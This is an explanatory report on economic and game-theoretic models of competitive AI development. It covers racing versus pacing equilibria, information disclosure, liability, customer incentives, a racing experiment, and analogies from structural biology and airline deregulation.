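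The loss cancels out completely only if the firm's own decision leaves the risk unchanged. In the example above, dropping out lowers the risk by five percentage points. If the loss from a disaster were 2,000 instead of 200, dropping out would reduce the firm's expected loss from disaster by 100, and the firm would do better to drop out even while its rival raced (−700 instead of −770). A developer that thinks AI could kill everyone, and that its own participation makes this even slightly more likely, would therefore need another reason to continue, such as a belief that it is more careful than whoever would take its place.

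UChicago Harris suggests that the model helps explain why AI executives warn about their technology and call for regulation while investing billions in it. Other explanations fit too. An executive who thought the danger was small, or who bore little of the loss, would also keep investing.

### Why a bigger budget can help or hurt

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. The extra resources lower the risk of doom when there are fewer firms than a critical number, and raise that risk when there are more.

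When AGI has a positive expected value, a firm may hurry partly because it wants the benefits soon. A bigger budget brings those benefits closer, so the firm has less reason to hurry and can afford more safety work. For example, it might spend 6 of an extra 10 units of budget on speed and 4 on safety.

When AGI has a negative expected value, a firm would rather it came later, so it is slightly less willing to spend on speed. If every firm's budget grows, AGI will arrive soon whatever this firm does, so the firm has less to gain from holding back. If its own budget grows by 10, it might spend 12 more on speed, taking the extra 2 from safety.

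This complicates proposals to limit developers' access to computing power. A limit would delay AGI however many firms were competing, but with only a few it could also make AGI more dangerous when it came. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. But nobody knows the critical number of competitors, so a government could not easily tell whether extra resources would make its own AI industry safer or more reckless.

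### Are two rivals better than ten?

A year before his paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, Polborn published *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), which presents a model in which more competitors make the race safer. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. A looser system is more powerful, but if any system passes some unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

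If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize or divide it between them. Each developer's share is *x*^α divided by the sum of *x*^α for all the developers, where *x* is how loose a developer's restrictions are. The exponent α measures how decisive a small advantage is. Against a single rival, a developer whose restrictions are 5% looser gets about 54% of the prize if α = 3 and about 81% if α = 30.

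A developer that is stricter about safety than its loosest rival gives up part of the prize without making anyone safer, because the danger comes from the loosest system. All the developers therefore end up as loose as the one that most wants to win chooses to be, even if the others care much less about winning.

The table gives the probability of a catastrophe in Polborn's numerical example, in which the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen and a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good.

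| Developers | Small advantages matter less (α = 3) | Small advantages are decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

These figures are for the safest equilibrium. Everyone dropping all restrictions is also always an equilibrium, because a developer gains nothing from restraint when all its rivals are completely reckless.

In this model, a lone developer would take no risk, since it gets the whole prize anyway. The danger is greatest with two developers, provided that neither would accept a coin toss between winning and a catastrophe. With more rivals, a slightly stronger system increases a developer's share by less, but a catastrophe is just as fatal to that developer.

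The models disagree about how the number of developers matters because they make different assumptions about the source of the danger. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the first AI can cause a disaster, so a team's carelessness matters only if that team wins. In Polborn's earlier model, every developer's system is in use, and any of them can cause the disaster. His later model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda returns to a race to be first, but the firms share a limited supply of resources, so each has a smaller budget when there are more of them.

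The models disagree about the effect of some mergers. If two companies merged into one, the risk would fall in both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Polborn's earlier one. If five companies merged into two, the risk would usually fall in Armstrong and colleagues' model and rise in Polborn's earlier one. Polborn's earlier model is closer to today's situation, in which several companies' systems are in use. A government that expected one company to gain a decisive lead would have more reason to use the other models.

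Polborn also gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs even though some of its physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to take any chance of ending humanity. He later decided that the work could continue if the chance was no more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model.

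### Safety work that improves the product

In all these models, safety makes a developer slower or its product weaker. But some safety work also makes products better. A chatbot that invents fewer facts is safer and more useful, and an AI agent that reliably follows instructions is less likely to delete its user's files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in quality, and argues that fierce competition should encourage considerable spending to prevent many types of accident.

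Suppose that, in a modified version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions improve a team's product enough to make up for half the speed it loses by taking them. The score becomes *c* − *s*/2, and if no capabilities are known, equilibrium safety becomes 2µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, the risk falls from 25% to zero for two teams and from 70% to 40% for five.

The reply is that companies will do the safety work that pays and neglect the rest. The same paper on insurance argues that frontier developers neglect forward-looking research into rare catastrophes, and cites a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Such stories can't establish how common the practice is. A company's total spending on safety wouldn't show whether it neglects the work that doesn't pay, since nearly all of the money could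 go to problems that customers notice. The models' predictions that developers will cut safety apply best to precautions whose benefits customers never see.

### A prize with more than one winner

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the first team to finish wins outright. The economist Jason Furman doubts this. In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), he says people joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but someone can use Claude even if all their friends use ChatGPT, and can switch between the two fairly easily. He compares AI models to cars that keep getting faster, even though most drivers have no use for one that does 500 miles an hour. He does expect being first to matter in cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best system may not work at all.

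Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to rush. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the loss from a disaster, *I* the cost of the investment and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the follower. The payoffs are

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

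Subtracting the second from the first removes *D*, so a firm prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π]. But the leader expects a profit only if *V* is greater than [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π]. When *V* is between those two values, firms compete to lead even though the leader expects a loss.

This example again uses invented numbers, with *I* = 10, π = 0.8 and *D* = 500. If the winner takes everything, firms compete to lead for any prize above 12.5, but the leader needs at least 137.5 to break even. If the follower gets 40% of the prize, firms compete to lead only when the prize is above 62.5, but the leader now needs about 229 to break even. Sharing therefore stops races for smaller prizes, but firms still race at a loss for prizes between 62.5 and about 229. With these numbers, the follower's share has to reach about 48% to prevent all races that the leader would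 win at a loss.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to study arrangements for sharing the winner's gains. If the losers receive a share of those gains, each team has less to fear from a rival's success, which has much the same effect as lowering enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams share discoveries as one way to build trust. The *Pigouvian Matchmaker* paper warns that sharing discoveries can also bring deployment forward and leave less time for safety research, so cooperation can increase the expected damage unless the firms pay a fee that reflects it.

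Even if Furman is right about the prize, developers may still cut safety because they respond to what they expect to win. He notes that their valuations and spending are what one would expect from companies trying to dominate a market. If their expectations are wrong, they may find out only after they have cut the precautions. In Polborn's model, even developers who divide the prize can take large risks if a small advantage brings a much larger share.

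### Rivals who watch and respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, and in Polborn's main model, all developers choose at the same moment. Real developers make such choices repeatedly. They can see what rivals release, slow down if a rival does, or add safeguards after an alarming test. Armstrong and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by suggesting that teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, with each reducing its safety a little in response to the others. But teams that can respond to each other in this way may also be able to raise their safety levels in response to each other.

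In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop AI over time, and each can stop permanently. After stopping, a firm still earns money from the technology it has built, but less if its rival continues. The danger comes from developing the most advanced system, so it lasts until both firms have stopped.

At each moment, a firm can compare the percentage rise in its profits from a little more development with the added risk of disaster. If another month would raise its profits by 3% and add a 1% risk, it continues. If another month would raise its profits by 1% and add a 2% risk, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

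If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then have no reason to continue alone. Competition can still take the technology further than a monopolist would. This result is much less gloomy than one in which firms race for a prize with negative value, but it depends on each firm seeing its rival's decision. Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms may race until disaster strikes if each learns slowly enough that the other has stopped.

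According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. The commitment has to be credible, because rivals have no reason to respond to a promise they don't believe.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know how the risk grows as the technology advances, but real developers must estimate it from incomplete tests and may disagree widely. If the danger comes from the least restricted system, as in Polborn's model, the most optimistic developer could set the level of risk for all the others, even if all of them sincerely want to avoid disaster.

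## When does competition lead developers to hold back?

A developer has more reason to slow down if its rival will notice and slow down too. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model this can't happen, because each firm decides only once. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms watch each other, but one that stops can never start again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms pause and resume whenever they like, and safety research progresses while they wait. Writing in September, the month Amodei called for pacing, they ask when firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without a government forcing them to.

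### Two firms and a moving threshold

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed of development from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, which neither firm can increase. If *g* is ½, the threshold rises half as fast as the capability of a firm developing at full speed.

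The danger depends only on the more capable of the two systems. While that system is at or below the threshold, the hazard (the chance per unit of time that disaster strikes, given that it hasn't yet) is zero. Above the threshold, the hazard is positive and may grow as the system gets further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because a system above the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

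Until a disaster occurs, a firm earns profits at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. The number α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if their capabilities rise by the same amount.

The analysis compares two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm develops at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two level firms race until they reach the threshold and then move along it at speed *g*. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm has fallen behind, it races to draw level, and the leader decides how far to go before slowing down to let it catch up.

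### When pacing pays

This example rescales one of Fudenberg and Koh's so that the numbers are annual rates. A firm that races raises its own profits at a rate of 20% a year (α = 0.2) and lowers its rival's at 10% (β = 0.1). Firms discount future profits at 30% a year (*r* = 0.3), and *g* is ½. The profits of two level firms therefore grow at 10% a year if both race and at 5% if both pace.

For two firms that start level at the threshold, the value of each strategy in years of current profit is

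Both pace: 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)] = 1/(0.3 − 0.05) = 4

Both race: 1/[*r* − (α − β) + λ_eff] = 1/(0.2 + λ_eff)

Here λ_eff is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would cost racing firms exactly as much as the changing one they actually face. Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when

λ_eff ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right side is the growth that each firm gives up when both slow down, which is 5% a year in this example.

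| Effective hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3 | 4 | Racing |
| 9% | 3.4 | 4 | Racing or pacing |
| 15% | 2.9 | 4 | Pacing |

At a constant hazard of 3% a year, the firms lose more growth by pacing than they gain in safety. Either firm can also secure at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does, so neither would agree to pace forever. Racing is reasonable here only from the firms' point of view. The same hazard adds up to a 26% chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and note that firms would pace more readily if they bore some of society's losses.

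At 9%, avoiding the danger is worth giving up 5% of growth but not 10%. A firm gives up 10% if it slows down alone, but only 5% if its rival slows down too, because the rival's progress then hurts it less. Each firm therefore slows down if it expects the other to do so and races otherwise, much like the coach companies in the stag hunt.

In Fudenberg and Koh's simulation of this middle case, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, finds that the rival won't slow down, and goes back to racing. It ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. A leader might therefore be able to test its rival's intentions without losing much.

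The upper boundary is (1 − *g*)α, or 10% in this example. Above it, a firm that is slightly ahead would rather hold the frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up, even if the rival never slows down. Always racing is then no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that got ahead wouldn't want to continue. The leader can hold the frontier there only while its rival's system is below the threshold. Once they are level, the leader can't remove the danger by itself.

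Firms can also sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if either one ever stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never rises above the upper boundary, this threat works exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together.

These results depend on where the firms start. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 9%, two evenly matched firms will pause only if safety needs less than about 15 months to catch up. If it needs longer, they would face the danger for the whole wait while their profits stood still, so they prefer to keep racing. Firms that would have paced at the threshold may therefore refuse to pause once they are well past it. Nobody knows how to measure this distance for real systems, so it is hard to say whether pacing is still in the leading companies' interest.

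### Faster safety research helps, but may not be enough

Firms give up less growth by keeping to a threshold that moves faster. Suppose the hazard jumps to 9% when the firms cross the threshold and remains at that level. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper boundary from 10% to 8%, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

But suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually, by three percentage points for each year's worth of full-speed development above the threshold. Racing and pacing are then both equilibria at *g* = 0.5, and they remain so however close *g* gets to 1. When safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, racing firms get ahead of it very slowly, so they face little danger for years. A firm that slows down gives up little but also gains little, and each still races if it expects the other to.

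A government that pays for more safety research can make pacing more attractive, but firms may still not do it. The government may also have to convince each firm that the other will slow down. Longer planning horizons encourage pacing when the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years of a race.

### Countries that fear a disaster more than defeat

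In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the most hostile teams fear a rival's success as much as a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) counts the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) separately, and that harm can outweigh the benefit of a risky victory. In its model, each country either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe.

A simplified calculation shows how this could lead to a moratorium. Suppose one country has paused, and its rival values winning alone at one unit more than a joint pause. If the rival races, its expected gain is 0.85 units, and its expected loss is 0.15 times the harm from a catastrophe. The rival therefore does better to pause if it considers a catastrophe more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning alone is good.

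A government that put the risk at 1% instead of 15% would pause only if it thought a catastrophe more than 99 times as bad. Two governments that consider a disaster equally bad could therefore still disagree about whether to stop, if only one believes the warnings. Agreement about the risk might matter as much to a moratorium as shared values.

### Does it help to know how close a rival is?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back partly because they can see each other's progress, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, making capabilities public can increase the danger. The case for AI companies disclosing more about their unreleased models therefore depends on which result is right.

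*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Two states compete, and each state's performance is again its capability minus the safety level it chooses. A state that leads in performance by *d* wins with probability 1/[1 + exp(−*md*)], where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and near certainty if *m* is 50. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

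When capabilities become public, the states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but if they learn that they are close, each is strongly tempted to cut safety to get ahead. The temptation is weaker when the outcome depends heavily on luck, because a small lead then adds little to the chance of winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' numerical example, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only if *m* is above about 6.

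They illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept secret how many it had. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Secrecy made this race worse. But openness also set off a race when the two countries were close. The Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model, but they are better evidence of how fast governments built missiles and satellites than of how many safety precautions they dropped.

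A race may also become more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. If AI develops the same way, openness about capabilities could make developers more careful at first and less careful near the end.

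A country that knows it is behind may hold back. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the model also implies that a wide performance gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, because a bitter rival that is far behind may prefer a dangerous gamble to certain defeat.

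### Secret progress makes restraint harder

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so rivals see their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model by assuming that a firm's capability becomes public, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag.

A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can then build a lead before its rival finds out. This lead equals the length of the lag multiplied by 1 − *g*. Once the rival starts racing too, it can't catch up, so the cheat keeps its higher profits until a disaster happens.

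In the earlier example with a constant hazard of 9%, pacing survives a lag of up to about six years. The limit falls to between ten and eleven months if the hazard is 6%, and to about five months if it is 5.5%. A delay of a few months between training and release would therefore matter only if the firms were already close to preferring a race. Shortening the lag doesn't guarantee restraint, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in these cases.

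The models give different results for openness because they differ in whether rivals can respond. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state makes a single decision about safety, so information about its rival can tempt or discourage it, but it has no later response to fear if it cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps watching its rival and adjusting its pace, so a firm that speeds up has to expect its rival to do the same. If the lag is long enough, that response comes too late and pacing collapses in this model too, unless the hazard is above the upper boundary.

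Real developers can respond to each other, which favours openness unless the race is so close to its end that whoever got ahead would win before anyone could react. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reveal progress on unreleased models. An evaluator might reduce the remaining danger by reporting whether a company was keeping to a promised pace, without publishing exactly how capable its models were. Test scores for released models already show that the leading American companies are close together, so some of the harm from revealing a close race may already have happened.

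### Waiting for someone else to go first

A company may also delay a launch to learn from a rival's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can each deploy a system in the first of two periods or spend that period testing it. A firm that deploys early finds out whether its system is safe and can withdraw it if it isn't, whereas tests may miss a danger. If both systems turn out to be safe, a firm that deployed before its rival keeps more than half the market.

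Suppose a safe system earns 100 in each period from the whole market, an unsafe one costs 1,100 in liability, and there is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe. Deploying without a test therefore loses 20 on average in the first period (90 − 110). Suppose also that tests are perfect and the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. Firms that deploy together share the market and the liability equally.

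The table gives one firm's expected profit over both periods, depending on how much of the market an early deployer keeps.

| What the firms do in the first period | It keeps 60% | It keeps 70% | It keeps 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Both deploy | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| This firm deploys, its rival tests | 34 | 43 | 52 |
| This firm tests, its rival deploys | 36 | 27 | 18 |

Both firms always do better if both test than if both deploy. If an early deployer keeps 60% of the market, each firm prefers to test whatever the other does. At 80%, each prefers to deploy whatever the other does, so each gets a payoff of 35 instead of the 45 it would get if both tested. At 70%, each prefers to do what its rival does, so both may deploy too early only because each fears missing out. The researchers find that when tests are perfect, premature deployment is more likely if the firms'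 systems are similar. Similar systems are more likely to both be safe, which leaves the firms competing for the same customers and makes a head start more valuable.

Imperfect tests can have the opposite effect. Suppose that tests catch only 80% of unsafe systems, the chance of danger is 12%, and an early deployer keeps 60% of the market. If both firms wait, each earns about 20. If one deploys first, it earns about 9, while the other learns whether its own system is safe without having to deploy it, and earns about 35. The firms' combined profit would rise from about 40 to 44 if one deployed first, but neither wants to go first.

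Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry". Entry is too low to maximize the firms' joint profits, but the public may be better off without the trial. When an unsafe system would do great harm to society, they find that neither firm should deploy in the first period unless second-period benefits count for considerably more than first-period ones.

This kind of caution lasts only until someone else takes the risk. A firm can also learn from a rival's trial only if the trial ends safely or the rival can contain the failure. In the model, a firm can always withdraw an unsafe system before it does more damage, but a developer that has published its system's weights can't.

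### Customers who pay for safer systems

Businesses that build products on AI models have their own reasons to want them to be safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies may therefore do extra safety training themselves or pay the developer more for a safer model.

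In Tsoy's main model, the developer bears none of the cost of these accidents but still earns more from a safer AI model, because the agencies will pay higher fees for it. Competition between the agencies increases the demand for safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

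How much more safety training the agencies aim for depends on the market. In Tsoy's model, each agency decides how much to invest based on how strongly its profits respond to its own costs. If five agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the cost of accidents halves each time the amount of safety data doubles, each agency aims for about 50% more safety training than would be best for the industry's joint profits. But each agency also earns less profit in a more crowded market, and total investment in safety can fall as competition increases.

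The developer often does less safety work than would be best for the industry. Every agency benefits from that work, but the developer recovers only part of the gain through the fees it negotiates. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay it to do more, but each bargains separately. Agencies may be able to keep some of the shortfall from making the final products less safe by doing their own training, although this may cost more than if the developer had done the work once for all of them.

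Complaints have a similar effect. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, says that customers' frustration with unreliable models pushes developers to fix them, and that one company's fix puts pressure on its competitors. Anthropic has popularised the phrase "race to the top" for the hope that competition can spread good safety practices in this way. The post accepts that the pressure produces some improvements but warns against relying on it.

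### People who aren't customers

Customers pay for protection against accidents that cost them money. A travel agency gains nothing if its chatbot's developer also prevents criminals from using the AI model to attack a hospital, and the criminals would prefer an AI model without that protection. Tsoy's economic model excludes catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. The analysis is good evidence that the market can reward reliability, but it can't show that the market will protect people who aren't the developer's customers.

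Customers also have little influence over systems they can't buy. A company may use its most capable model for its own research for months before releasing it. If that model causes harm in the meantime, no customer will have had the chance to demand a safer one.

Liability can make a developer pay for some of the harm it does to strangers. Choi and colleagues find that a single firm has the right incentive when its liability is the same fraction of the harm to society as its profit is of the total benefit of a safe system. If customers gain twice as much as the firm earns, its profit is a third of the total benefit, so its liability should be a third of the harm. With less liability, the firm deploys too readily. Even with the right amount, competition can make two firms deploy too early, and Choi and colleagues see this as an argument for direct regulation such as the EU's AI Act.

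A large enough disaster would do more damage than a company could pay for. By the same ratio, $6 trillion of damage would call for $2 trillion in liability, which would bankrupt a company worth $1 trillion and still leave half the bill unpaid. The losses of the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are also limited, since a disaster costs them only their future profits. They may hold back to avoid a disaster that would put them out of business, but neither would have a reason to slow down to avoid one that ruined other people and left both firms in business.

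## Do people take more risks when they race?

The models in the last two sections describe what developers would do if they consistently pursued their interests. Real people may be more timid or more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a simplified AI race and recorded their choices.

### A race for £2

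The researchers recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each participant played a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

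Participants earned points throughout the race. If both chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and in a tie each player got 50.

Choosing Unsafe raised the winner's risk of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The loser faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a player who won after choosing Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

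The table gives a player's expected points if both players make the same choice in every round.

| What the players always choose | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| This player Unsafe, rival Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| This player Safe, rival Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival's choice, as in the coach companies' stag hunt.

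But players could also change their minds between rounds, which put anyone who always chose Safe at a disadvantage. In a nine-round race against such a player, someone who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, choosing Unsafe once carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 points instead of the 59 from a tie.

### The predictions that failed

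Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose it about 56% of the time in both groups.

They also expected people's general attitude to risk to matter. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. These picks did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

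The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people weren't behaving as the original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two. But it also played at least four months after the 60% group began, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age and sex, the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

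A 90% risk deterred people surprisingly little. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that, at this level of risk, the only equilibrium was for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other, so neither would ever choose Unsafe. Real participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, although they had all passed a test on the rules.

### Copying a careless rival

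The data did not support the researchers' predictions, so they looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than confirmed predictions, because a researcher who tries enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance.

The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Among participants who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds were about 1.8 times as high (a regression coefficient of 0.607). For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, this raises the probability to about 65%.

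The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although it gave the paper its title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% in one of the two full specifications (*p* = 0.048). In the other, which leaves out what the participant did in the first round, the reduction was 21% and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). Being ahead didn't make participants more careful if they had just chosen Unsafe.

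The copying may be weaker than it looks. Some pairs were more reckless than others throughout, and in such a pair each player's Unsafe moves will tend to follow the other's even if neither is copying. The researchers had also registered a model to test attitudes to risk, which gives each pair its own baseline. In that model, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, and the effect just misses the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han describe these results as associations rather than causes.

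If people do copy their rivals, they may copy restraint as well as recklessness. That would help, because pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on players answering restraint with restraint.

The experiment can't show whether racing makes people take more risks, because everyone in it was racing. It had no comparison group of people who played alone or shared a prize. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often gambled more when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize, though the results varied with the rules.

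Reckless players also risked only their own £2 and could not hurt their rivals. Second place was the safest position, whereas in an AI catastrophe the company in second place might suffer as much as the leader. Sharing the risk could make people more careful, since they would be endangering others as well as themselves, or less careful, since their own restraint would protect them less from a reckless rival.

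### Scientists who fear being scooped

Competition varies in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Scientists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on objective measures of quality, such as how detailed the experimental data are. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) used these scores to study how competition affects the quality of the work.

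To estimate how much attention each protein was likely to attract, they predicted how often other researchers would cite its structure, using facts that scientists knew in advance, such as the species it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other on the promising proteins. Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that drop would move a structure from the middle of the field to roughly the bottom quarter.

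Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of the proteins, in case important ones are harder to work on, and the difference in quality shrank by only about a tenth. They also looked at publicly funded groups that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals and have less reason to care about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more promising, but much less steeply. Subtracting their decline from everyone else's leaves a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which is a more cautious estimate of the effect of competition.

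Structures in the database for which two teams actually raced were hardly worse than the rest, which is an awkward result for Hill and Stein. They reply that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, but the database records only actual rivals. Their survey suggests that scientists fear rivals a great deal. Even when asked to imagine an unglamorous project, structural biologists put the chance of a competing team at 57% on average. By Hill and Stein's fairly narrow definition, races occurred for about 8% of structures outside the publicly funded groups.

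In the same survey, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They randomly told some that another team was almost certainly working on it, and told the rest that a rival was very unlikely. Those told to expect a rival said they would spend 11 months finishing the project, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index that included repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis.

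The scientists answered questions about an imaginary project, and only about a tenth of those invited completed the survey. But the two groups differed only in the competition they were told to expect, so the survey is better evidence about cause than the race experiment. It also suggests that people under pressure cut the time they spend much more than they cut checks. More than 8,000 scientists from structural biology and other fields answered the same questions, and in every field those facing a rival planned to finish sooner.

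Other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the database began in 1971.

### Airlines after 1978

Competition can also increase without an obvious loss of safety. In 1978 the United States began to let airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. Many people worried that airlines would spend less on maintenance and pilots so they could sell cheaper tickets.

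Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, calculated the trend in airline accident rates from 1955 to 1977 and checked whether later years departed from it. Accidents kept getting rarer at about the same pace, and the estimated effect of deregulation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, but that may have been chance. Oster (2012) reports that the established airlines had 0.46 fatal accidents per million departures between 1970 and 1978, and 0.22 between 1979 and 1985.

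Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%, according to research that Rose reviews, while accidents of all kinds fell by 54%. If airlines had been neglecting maintenance, equipment failure should have caused a larger share of accidents. Another researcher followed 42 jet engines and found that airlines were sending them to the workshop less often. The engines shut down no more often than before, so some of what looked like neglect may have been efficiency.

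The evidence is less reassuring for weaker companies. On 19 airlines that began flying jets after deregulation, the risk of death was about one in 870,000 flights, compared with one in 11.8 million on established airlines. But only three of the 19 had fatal accidents, so the first figure is very uncertain. Rose's own research found that when an airline's operating margin was five percentage points higher, its rate of fatal accidents the following year was more than 15% lower. This link was strongest among smaller airlines and may not exist for the very largest.

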